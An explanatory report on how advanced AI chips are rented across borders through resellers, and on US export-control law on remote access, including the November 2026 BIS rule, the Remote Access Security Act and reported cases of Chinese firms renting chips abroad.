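# Foreign resellers of cloud computing: customer verification, liability and enforcement when AI compute is rented across borders

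## How is computing power resold across borders?

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over a network. A customer pays to use processors, storage and network capacity in someone else's data center and runs its own software there, often from another country. The basic form is called infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), a law firm's note on a proposed US regulation, says the Commerce Department had in mind a service whose customers manage little of the hardware but choose the operating system, storage and applications. This sets IaaS apart from a finished product such as a chatbot, whose users cannot choose what the machines run.

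A company that rents computing capacity can rent it out again. The 2024 proposal defined a "foreign reseller" as a foreign person who opens an account for cloud services and then supplies some or all of the capacity to someone else (Greenberg Traurig, 2024). Most reselling is routine, but it became a national security concern because of the chips that train and run large AI models. Chinese companies cannot buy the most advanced of these chips without a US license, and for years US law was much less clear about whether they could rent them.

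Before November 2026, US export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China and to companies headquartered there, but those companies could rent capacity in data centers elsewhere, including some in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). An article in the National Law Review (2026) connects this rental market with a jump in chip imports by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips despite their much smaller share of the world economy. Smuggling onward into China probably explains part of the jump too, but the article has no figures that separate the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods, responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026),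 in force since November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, which binds immediately while the agency still collects comments.

### From chip designer to end user

The chain starts with a sale of hardware. Nvidia designs the H100, one of the restricted chips, and a contract factory makes it. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE mount the chips in servers, commonly eight to a machine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the hardware then reaches buyers. Some customers buy from the chip designer, some from a server builder, and some through distributors. The few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with the final buyer. They sell to hardware resellers around the world, many of them small firms. Sellers rely mostly on what the next firm in the chain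 tells them about itself: its name, business address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some sellers compare these details with the local business register.

A reseller of computing power, or compute, sells time on machines that stay where they are, while a hardware reseller sells the machines themselves and ownership passes to the buyer.

A data center owner may use the space for its own servers or lease floor space, electricity, cooling and network connections to tenants that bring theirs. A landlord typically charges each tenant for the power capacity it reserves. The landlord knows who the tenant is and how much electricity it draws, and sees the racks and the people who come to service them, but normally can't log in to the machines.

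The cloud operator owns or leases the servers, links them into a cluster (a group of computers that can work on one task together) and sells their use by the hour or for a fixed term. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) places such compute providers in the supply chain between chip makers and the AI companies that use the chips. A provider has at least billing information and basic technical data on how the hardware runs. The paper argues that a provider could probably use these to tell whether a customer is training a large model or answering requests with a finished one, and could estimate how much computation the job used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not check what data went into the training or whether the customer ran a particular test on the model.

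All this describes a provider that deals with the user directly. When the user goes through a reseller, the operator's logs may still show 500 chips running at full load for six weeks. But the account, name and payment details are the reseller's, so the logs don't identify the user.

The reseller's customer runs software on the chips and serves its own clients, who may be people typing questions into an app or companies building a model into their products. These clients buy the model's output, and few of them know which country it was produced in. Heim and colleagues exclude sellers of ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, because access to a model gives no control over the underlying hardware.

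Once the servers are in place, only data and results cross a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. The November 2026 rule does not define "remote access", but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the usual meaning as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the chips themselves, or any software or technology. The customer sends in code and training data and gets back answers or the weights of a trained model, which are the numbers adjusted during training. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a laptop.

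### Four forms of resale

The commercial forms of resale differ mainly in how much the first seller can learn about the last buyer.

An authorized reseller of a large cloud provider signs a partner agreement, opens accounts with the provider and bills its own customers, usually adding advice and technical support. The provider keeps the machines and the usage logs, so it can monitor every account, even where it knows the end customer only through the reseller. The 2024 definition of a foreign reseller fits this arrangement most closely.

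In a sublease, a company rents entire servers for months or years and sublets them whole to a subtenant, who controls everything from the operating system upward. The 2024 proposal distinguished "managed" services, in which the provider handles part of the configuration or maintenance, from "unmanaged" ones, in which the provider only has to keep the product available, according to Cozen O'Connor. Subleases tend to be closer to unmanaged services. The middleman may only handle the contract and payments, and have no technicians who have worked on the servers. The owner's technicians can see only that the machines are busy and that the tenant pays on time.

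Specialist GPU clouds rent out little besides AI chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. Besides selling to AI developers, such a firm can sell wholesale to another cloud company, which resells the capacity under its own brand. The buyer may be far larger and better known than the seller. A check on the buyer then finds no problems, but the seller still doesn't know which of the buyer's customers will use its chips.

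Online marketplaces rent out chips from many owners. The marketplace's website lists idle machines, the customer picks by price and chip type, and the platform takes the payment and starts the job. The owner may know only that a job ran, and the customer may not know whose machine ran it. Small, scattered groups of chips suit small jobs, because training a large AI system required chips in one physical place as of 2024, according to Heim and colleagues. A marketplace that lists whole clusters avoids this limitation.

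Most computing power is resold for ordinary commercial reasons unrelated to export controls. A company in Jakarta may want a contract in Indonesian, an invoice in rupiah that its tax office accepts, and phone support during local office hours, and a foreign cloud provider may find it cheaper to leave these to a partner. Long commitments usually cost less per hour than short ones, so a reseller can sign a one-year contract and sell the capacity by the week. Idle AI servers are also expensive, which gives a firm whose project ends early a strong reason to sublet. The presence of an intermediary is therefore weak evidence of evasion, and a regulator that treated every intermediary as suspect would spend most of its time on ordinary businesses.

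### The terms of export control

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The simplest kind of export is a shipment out of the United States. Some shipments of controlled items need a license from BIS, depending on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what purpose.

US export controls continue to apply after goods leave the United States. Moving a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its end user or end use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either can require a license, which foreign companies must obtain just as American companies must. Avellar and Grunewald quote the US government's maxim that "the law follows the goods". The EAR can also cover a chip that has never been in the United States, under the foreign direct product rule, which applies to certain items that foreign factories make with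 US technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that for advanced computing items, this rule applies to every destination.

In-country transfer is the broadest of these terms. In BIS's view, a chip can undergo one without being moved. Under the November 2026 rule, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed in a foreign data center can need a new authorization if the use of their computing capacity changes. This differs sharply from BIS's earlier advice that a company that only provides computing capacity ships nothing to the user. Lawyers still dispute whether renting out a chip can count as exporting it.

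The controls use two separate tests to identify the companies they target. One is based on location. Country Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, 22 by the National Law Review's count, including China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China, but Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately. The rules apply to any company that has its headquarters in one of these places or whose ultimate parent does. This section calls either one a "restricted company". A subsidiary with a Singapore registration, a Singapore address and a Singaporean director is still a restricted company if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Hangzhou.

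The other test is whether the customer is on BIS's Entity List. The list names foreign companies and organizations, and sellers need a license to supply them with the items specified in each entry. Many restricted companies are not on the list, so a seller that only searches it for its customer's name will miss them. To find them, the seller has to trace who owns the customer.

BIS also needs a measure of how much computing power is at stake, and uses total processing performance, or TPP. For a single chip, TPP is twice the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, the basic step of AI arithmetic, and the factor of two counts both halves. The National Law Review article puts the H100 at 15,832, which corresponds to 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a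 second, times eight. Adding up the chips in a group gives aggregate TPP, so for 1,000 of them:

1,000 × 15,832 = 15,832,000

The November 2026 rule sets its threshold for data centers that serve restricted companies at an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or 758 H100s. TPP measures how much computation the machines can do per second, while rentals are billed by the hour. A thousand H100s rented for a day have the same aggregate TPP as a thousand rented for a year, although the year-long rental provides 365 times as much computation.

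### One cluster and four firms

An invented case shows how the pieces fit. A thousand H100s, in 125 servers, stand in a data center in Malaysia. Four firms have a part in renting them out and using them:

- The Landlord, a Malaysian company, owns the building and leases out space and power.
- The Owner, a Singapore company, bought the servers in 2025 from a US server builder and rents them out.
- The Reseller, a company in the Philippines, has taken all 125 servers on a one-year contract.
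- The Subsidiary, registered in Singapore, rents the whole cluster from the Reseller. Its ultimate parent (the Parent) is an AI developer with headquarters in China.

The server builder shipped the machines from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia, which the EAR treats as a reexport. The buyer was not a restricted company. If the Owner had placed the same order in December 2026, the destination alone would have made a license necessary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists Malaysia among the countries to which the new rule extends that requirement, with an exception for certain US-related parties. A Singapore-owned buyer would not obviously qualify for the exception.

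The servers do not move after delivery. The Owner signs with the Reseller, and the Reseller with the Subsidiary. The Parent's engineers log in from China through accounts the Subsidiary has set up, send training data to Malaysia, and three months later download the weights of a finished model. The Parent builds a chatbot on it and sells subscriptions in Europe. Each contract names only the two firms that signed it. In principle, the number of steps makes no difference to BIS, because the November 2026 rule covers both direct and indirect access to computing power, but in practice it greatly affects what each party knows.

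| Fact | Server builder | Landlord | Owner | Reseller | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers of the servers | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Electricity use | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Number of chips rented, and for how long | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training a model or running a finished one | No | A hint, from electricity use | Probably, from usage data | Perhaps | Yes |
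| Name of the Reseller | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the Subsidiary | No | No | Only if it asks | Yes | Yes |
| The Parent's headquarters in China | No | No | Only if it asks | Only if it traces ownership | Yes |
| Code, training data and finished model | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The server builder is the firm that US authorities can reach most easily, but it knows the least about how the chips are used. The Subsidiary knows exactly how they are used but has the strongest reason to keep quiet. The Reseller sits between them and is the first firm down the chain that routinely learns both the size of the rental and the name of the user. It may still not know that the user is a restricted company. According to Cozen O'Connor, the 2024 proposal would have had resellers collect each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses.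 Nearly all of the Subsidiary's details would point to Singapore, including the IP addresses if the Parent's engineers connected through the Subsidiary's office.

The Owner can ask the Reseller who is using the machines, but has to rely on the answer. If the chain included a second reseller, the Owner would need true answers from two firms, one of which it has no contract with.

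## Does renting a controlled chip count as exporting it?

From 2009 on, BIS's published answer was no. It gave its reasons in advisory opinions, which are letters that tell an inquirer how the EAR applies to a particular set of facts. BIS (2009) concerned cloud computing and grid computing (running a customer's programs on a loosely linked group of computers). BIS decided that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale).

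BIS treated the results of the computing separately. A customer who sends them to another country may be exporting data, but the exporter is then the customer, not the provider, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. In the invented case of the Malaysian cluster, the Parent's engineers download a finished model to China. Under the 2009 reasoning, the Owner has not exported that model, and nobody has exported the chips to China, because they are still in Malaysia.

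Two later opinions built on the first. The 2011 opinion concerned "deemed exports", which occur when someone inside the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national. BIS concluded that a cloud provider needs no deemed export license for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data, again because the provider is not the exporter. BIS (2014) found that letting customers use an application over a network without downloading it is not an export of software either. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with letting the online software industry grow without having to treat every customer interaction as a possible export.

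In 2016 BIS added a related provision to the EAR itself. A company can store unclassified technology or source code on a foreign server without exporting it if the company encrypts the data end to end to a set standard and does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. An export occurs when someone abroad receives the password or decryption key. In each of these cases BIS asked whether a person had obtained something controlled. A person who can decrypt a chip design has obtained the design, but a person who trains a model on an H100 obtains the model without learning how to build an H100.

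Latham & Watkins notes that BIS tied the opinions to specific facts, addressed them to providers and never meant them as a full set of rules for the cloud. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) adds that giving someone remote access to controlled technology can be an export, and that US persons who support certain activities may need a license even if no chip moves. Still, Freshfields told clients in July 2026 that US controls did not generally stop data centers from renting chips to customers who could not buy them.

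### "For an entity"

BIS began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it published two companion rules, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One control from that round, § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, requires a license to send advanced chips and servers to a third country if they are "for an entity" that meets the headquarters test for a restricted company.

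The word "for" later became important because a chip shipped *for* a company, unlike one shipped *to* it, could go to a data center that another firm owns. BIS did not expressly say in 2023 that "for" included providing the chip's computing power as a service, according to the National Law Review.

Covington's *US Expands October 7 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) noted that BIS had imposed no restrictions on IaaS providers and was asking for comments on whether to regulate them. Baker McKenzie (2023) also listed the use of cloud services to develop AI models among the topics the rules had not fully addressed.

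The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, was among those who replied to BIS. In its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, CSET advised against controls on US companies that provide IaaS to Chinese customers, partly because the headquarters test already covered its main concern, a Chinese cloud provider's own data centers outside China, where the restricted company owns the chips. CSET treated the case of a restricted company that only rents chips as a separate, still-open question.

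### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's next attempt was much broader. On January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with terms that depended on the destination, the amount of computing power and the buyer's security. A customer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The rule also added a control on the weights of certain advanced models.

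The AI Diffusion Rule did not depend on treating a rental as an export, because it covered chips and model weights, which one party can transfer to another. By controlling shipments to almost every country, it would have given BIS influence over who built large data centers abroad and perhaps, through license terms, some over their customers.

It never had that effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. In the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure about the parts of the rule that restated earlier BIS guidance.

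BIS also issued guidance in May 2025 on cloud providers that train AI models for companies based in D:5 countries. According to the National Law Review, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can power roughly 7,000 of them. That is about nine times the 758 that now make up the threshold for serving restricted companies, although the 2025 figure described a whole facility and the new one counts only the capacity that restricted companies can use. BIS can use such guidance to tell exporters what to look for under existing rules, but not to add a license requirement.

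### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress tried to settle the question by statute. BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets the executive branch control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would let it control remote access to those items as well.

The House text of H.R. 2683, printed in the Congressional Record as the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's location. The access must be at least negligent, and the Secretary of Commerce must determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill adds "remote access" alongside exports and transfers throughout ECRA, including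 the sections on licensing and penalties, and extends several provisions to whoever provides the access. It does not change the standard of intent for criminal liability. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

RASA would not require anyone to get a license until BIS wrote regulations defining which items, customers and uses are covered. Latham & Watkins points out that those regulations could extend well beyond AI chips.

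An earlier version of the bill passed the House in September 2024 and stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Lawler said in the debate that, under existing law, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that the laws did not "explicitly cover" such access. Another supporter, Michael Baumgartner, said the Commerce Department could require a license if a Chinese firm wanted to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data center, an example almost identical to the later BIS rule.

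The Senate version, S. 3519, is narrower. It covers only access through IaaS by persons connected with China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Hong Kong or Macau. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a publication by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), criticizes the limit to IaaS and recommends adding platform as a service (PaaS), because a company could train the same model on the same chips either way. It uses IaaS if it rents bare servers and installs its own training software, and PaaS if it uploads its data to a managed service that runs the training.

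The House definition has the opposite problem. IAPS thinks it is broad enough to include finished software that customers use online, which would let BIS control access to AI models as well as chips. The Secretary of Commerce has already informed Anthropic, a US AI developer, by letter that it needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to transfer them to foreign nationals. The letter described an export as sending or taking the model out of the United States, but Anthropic responded by shutting off access to the models. IAPS infers that the company thought the requirement covered remote use. IAPS doubts that BIS clearly has the power to control remote use of models today.

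At the end of July 2026, Freshfields gave RASA a meaningful chance of passing, possibly as part of the annual defense bill. RASA had not become law by November 18, 2026, the date of WilmerHale's note. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### A license for the hardware or for the service

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the November 2026 rule without waiting for Congress. It calls the new control, § 744.24, "a logical extension of existing controls". Companies already needed a license to ship advanced chips for restricted companies, and now they also need one to ship chips to data centers that will rent large amounts of computing power to those companies.

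Part of that argument is sound. BIS summarized its powers under ECRA in an unrelated rule from the same month, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). They include identifying end uses that threaten national security and restricting exports for those uses. If BIS can require a license for a machine tool because the buyer will make missile parts with it, it can presumably require one for a server because the buyer will rent it to a restricted company, since it would still be licensing a shipment. BIS had already attached remote-access conditions to chip shipments. Its January rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires licensees' buyers to screen their customers so that unauthorized parties can't use the chips remotely.

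If the service itself required a license, the data center would need permission to rent out its chips whether or not anyone was shipping, selling or repurposing hardware. RASA would let BIS create such a requirement. The table compares the two approaches for a restricted company that rents 1,000 H100s, which is above the threshold in the new rule.

| Situation | Does the November 2026 rule require a license? | Could BIS require one under the House version of RASA? |
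|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships new chips to a foreign data center that will rent them to the company | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign data center switches installed chips from a permitted customer to the company | Yes, because BIS counts the switch as an in-country transfer | Yes |
| The company has rented the chips since before the rule, and nothing changes | BIS says the data center needs one within 90 days, but the legal basis is unclear | Yes |
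| The company rents chips in a data center in Texas | No | Yes |

The second case depends on the definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use. BIS can argue that a data center makes such a change when it begins renting its chips to a restricted company. A critic would answer that the chips are still running customers' programs, and only the customer is new. BIS could reply that a change of end user also counts as a transfer. But the 2009 opinion was about such customers, and BIS held then that they received nothing subject to the EAR.

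BIS has even less to rely on in the third case, because there is neither a shipment nor a change of use. It tells such data centers to get a license or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition the license would lift. The wording suggests that a data center that ignores the deadline would have trouble buying more chips, since BIS can restrict those sales through its ordinary power over exports. It is much less certain that continuing the old rental would break the law.

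Under the hardware approach, § 744.24 doesn't apply to the chips in the Texas case because nobody has exported them, as the National Law Review points out. A restricted company could therefore rent a cluster in Texas, while a data center in Malaysia would need a license to rent it the same cluster. This difference makes little sense as security policy, but it follows from BIS using a power over exports, and it is some evidence that BIS tried to stay within the statute.

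Lawyers disagree about how far the rule goes beyond that power. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud services without entirely reversing it. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finds that the rule controls both the export of chips and their use once they are abroad. WilmerHale objects most directly, arguing that BIS appears to be regulating a service that non-US companies provide. It adds that BIS had backed RASA, apparently on the premise that regulating such a service required a change in the law.

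BIS's support for the bill weakens its position because it suggests that the agency doubted it could require licenses for rentals as such. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model by using the chips remotely. But an agency may also support a bill because it wants broader or clearer powers, and RASA would give BIS power over the Texas case and much else. This history is therefore weak evidence about BIS's authority over new shipments, but it is a more serious problem for BIS where the chips were already abroad.

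The rule also has an unusual origin. According to BIS's announcement (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed that it be issued. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

### The 50 percent reading

In the preamble explaining the rule, BIS also wrote that § 744.23(a)(3) "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments that name a restricted company as the recipient or end user. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now reads "for an entity" to mean "on behalf of" one, and it gives two examples. In the first, the restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly. In the second, it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center's computing capacity, with more than 50 percent of the total.

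This test is separate from the threshold in § 744.24, and the two can give opposite answers:

- A restricted company rents all of a data center's 500 H100s. Their aggregate TPP is about 7.9 million, below the 12 million threshold, but the company's share is 100 percent. On BIS's reading, shipping those chips required a license.
- Another restricted company rents 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a larger data center. Its share is only 10 percent, so the old control does not apply, but it has access to about 15.8 million TPP and the new control does.

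The Subsidiary's share of the data center's capacity depends on what counts as the data center. In the invented case, the Subsidiary rents every server the Owner has in the Malaysian building. If other firms keep four times as many chips there, the Subsidiary uses 100 percent of the Owner's capacity but 20 percent of the building's. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) also warns that the reading may make it hard to rent "bare-metal" servers, whole machines without the provider's software layer, to restricted companies.

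BIS presents the 50 percent reading as a clarification, so in its view the requirement has applied since the 2023 rules took effect, and companies that broke it should report themselves. The National Law Review calls this retroactive and writes sarcastically of a prohibition that had existed all along without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable". Even after BIS published its reading, other firms still described the earlier law as if it had not covered rentals. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the new rule addresses a gap, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

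BIS can reconcile section 744.23 with the 2009 opinion. The opinion addressed whether a cloud provider exports anything to its customer, while section 744.23 covers the earlier shipment of chips to the provider and whom that shipment was for. Shipping a chip abroad to rent it to a restricted company could therefore require a license even if renting it out is not an export. The difficulty for BIS is that it seems not to have stated publicly until November 2026 that such shipments need a license.

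### How a court might see it

A company challenging the rule would have trouble getting into court. According to BIS's summary of ECRA, the agency can issue rules without prior notice and comment, and the same section of the act exempts its decisions from ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger would probably have to argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its statutory authority or had violated the Constitution. Or it could wait until BIS tried to penalize it and raise the objection as a defense.

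Judges would decide for themselves what ECRA allows, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). BIS would still have a good case on new shipments, since ECRA expressly mentions end uses and courts are reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security. Its case on changes of use is weaker, because a judge would have to accept that a different customer logging in can count as a transfer of the chips. Judges tend to give little weight to bills that have not passed, so RASA's history would probably matter less than the words of the existing law.

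The 50 percent reading raises a different question because it is BIS's interpretation of its own regulation. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts defer to such a reading only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and the agency's view is reasonable and does not come as an unfair surprise. "For an entity" is arguably ambiguous, but surprise is a larger obstacle. BIS had told cloud providers since 2009 that they were not exporting. It asked for comments on regulating them in the same month that it wrote the words "for an entity", and then backed a bill to give it the power to do so. An exporter in 2024 also could not have worked out from those three words that the limit was 50 percent.

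A court could accept BIS's reading for some past shipments and reject it for others. If the server builder in the invented case had known in 2025 that the Parent had chosen the machines, was paying for them through the Owner and would be the only user, the chips would have been "for" the Parent in the ordinary sense, and the builder could hardly claim surprise. If instead the Owner had bought the servers for general rental and the Subsidiary had become a customer through the Reseller months later, the builder would have shipped them for the Owner, and BIS would have to show that the later rental was itself a transfer.

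## How have Chinese companies rented chips they cannot buy?

The known cases range from a broker with a few hundred servers in Australia to a lease of 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia. In most of them the chips stayed outside China, and the rental was legal on the usual reading of US law before November 2026. Customers often hid their identity anyway, because some cloud companies and Nvidia were stricter than the law. Most of the evidence comes from journalists who used company filings, customs records, internal documents and unnamed sources. It shows who signed the contracts much more clearly than who used the chips.

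### Pseudonymous rentals in 2024

Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers with H100 chips. In June 2024 his company sent more than 300 of the servers to a data center in Brisbane, Australia. Three weeks later they were running AI jobs for a company in Beijing, according to Globes, an Israeli business newspaper. At eight chips per server, 300 servers hold 2,400 H100s, with an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of about 38 million, three times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

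Aw's platform used smart contracts, which recorded the terms of each deal in a public digital ledger. The ledger identified buyer and seller only by strings of letters and numbers, and the buyer paid in cryptocurrency. Aw said that even he might not know who a buyer was, and that Chinese AI companies often added another layer of anonymity by dealing through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere. Operators like Aw put large clusters in one place, often for a particular customer.

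Lawyers familiar with US sanctions thought that the buyers, sellers and brokers were breaking no law. Aw was planning another cluster, this one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, for a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. He argued that such customers were legally Singaporean, but that makes no difference under the headquarters test. A stronger argument was that the customer received no chips, though BIS's 50 percent reading would weaken it. Under that reading, if Aw's company sent the servers to Brisbane for the Beijing company, and that company used more than half of the data center's capacity, the shipment needed a license even in 2024.

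Joseph Tse, who had worked for an AI startup in Shanghai, described a similar rental inside the United States. His employer could not get permission to rent from Amazon Web Services, so it used a platform that pooled chips from different owners. The platform assembled more than 400 H100 servers in a California data center to help train the startup's model. Edge Matrix Computing, another such platform, quoted large buyers less than $2 an hour for an H100. At $2, the roughly 3,200 chips in those servers would have cost about $4.6 million a month. Tse said the pseudonymous system protected users' privacy but also made it hard to hold anyone responsible if something went wrong.

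Export controls did not apply to the chips in California, just as they did not apply to the Texas cluster. The startup's only known obstacle was a private company's customer policy, which it avoided by choosing a provider that asked fewer questions.

### Training data carried to Malaysia

In March 2025, engineers from a Chinese AI company flew to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data in their suitcases, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted by Antyweb, a Polish technology site. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit connection would take about a week without interruption, so the trip may have saved some time. It also avoided a large cross-border transfer that someone might have noticed.

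More importantly, the contracts hid who the customer was. One Chinese company, apparently the same one, first used a Malaysian data center through an intermediary in Singapore. Nvidia then tightened its audits, and local providers began to require customers to have a formal presence in Malaysia. The company responded by setting up a Malaysian firm with local directors, which its Chinese headquarters controlled. This allowed the provider to show auditors a Malaysian tenant.

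Antyweb describes the arrangement as fully legal, because no chip entered China and the Chinese company only rented. A supplier would still have needed a license to ship the same servers to the Malaysian firm, which would have been a restricted company. Local directors could mislead a data center or an Nvidia auditor about one customer, but US officials already knew about the general practice. Thea Kendler, who used to run export controls at the Commerce Department, acknowledged that Chinese companies had been using American technology remotely for some time.

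### Leases by Tencent and Moonshot

Some Chinese companies have rented chips openly. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asian data centers from Oracle, a US cloud provider, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* in Tom's Hardware. As reported, the deal involves no intermediary or disguise. Even if all the chips were H100s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would be almost 1.6 billion, about 130 times the new threshold. ByteDance and Alibaba were seeking similar long leases, and most of the data centers involved ran chips such as Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that nobody may sell to China.

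The case of Moonshot AI, the Chinese startup that develops the Kimi models, is harder to classify because two news reports describe its alleged use of servers in Thailand differently. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of training its K3 model on the outputs of an Anthropic model. According to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he also said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, another Blackwell product, and had accessed GB300 servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". In Reuters' report in The Standard, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, the claim is that Moonshot acquired the servers and used them in Thailand.

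A supplier needed a license under the 2023 rules to ship GB300 servers to Thailand for Moonshot to own. But if a Thai company owned the servers and Moonshot logged in as one of several customers, the rental was probably lawful in July 2026. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, and a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios' comments "entirely unfounded".

After the accusation, Moonshot discussed renting Blackwell capacity in Europe. One source told reporters that the talks covered clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs, which Moonshot would use for inference (running finished models for its users). According to Tom's Hardware, a source told CNBC of a proposal that Moonshot pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Cloud companies and their lenders were charging for the risk that the US government would ban such rentals while they were still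 paying for the chips.

### Megaspeed's owners and its standing with Nvidia

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Alice Huang, a businesswoman who had spent most of her career in China, helped the Chinese gaming company 7Road spin off its overseas subsidiary early in 2023. She briefly owned the business through the British Virgin Islands and sold it that November to Swiftdata, a Singapore company that was only weeks old, according to Bloomberg's reporting in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*.

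Swiftdata has one director, Tan Yong Pong, who joined Megaspeed's board on the day Alice Huang left it. Huang kept a role at Megaspeed after that, since Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* describes a visit by reporters to Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026. They found what seemed to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing either company. A year earlier, they had seen no sign of activity at Megaspeed's office.

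Megaspeed's ownership matters because the company would itself have been restricted if its ultimate parent were in China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had checked, and that Megaspeed was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times investigation. The empty office and the interior design firm are good reasons to ask who controls Megaspeed, but they are not evidence of a Chinese parent.

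Nvidia gave Megaspeed a valuable endorsement by making it an official Nvidia Cloud Partner. By Bloomberg's count, it did so within four days of Megaspeed's creation. Megaspeed went on to buy Nvidia hardware worth about $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg's analysis of Malaysian and Indonesian trade records, and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

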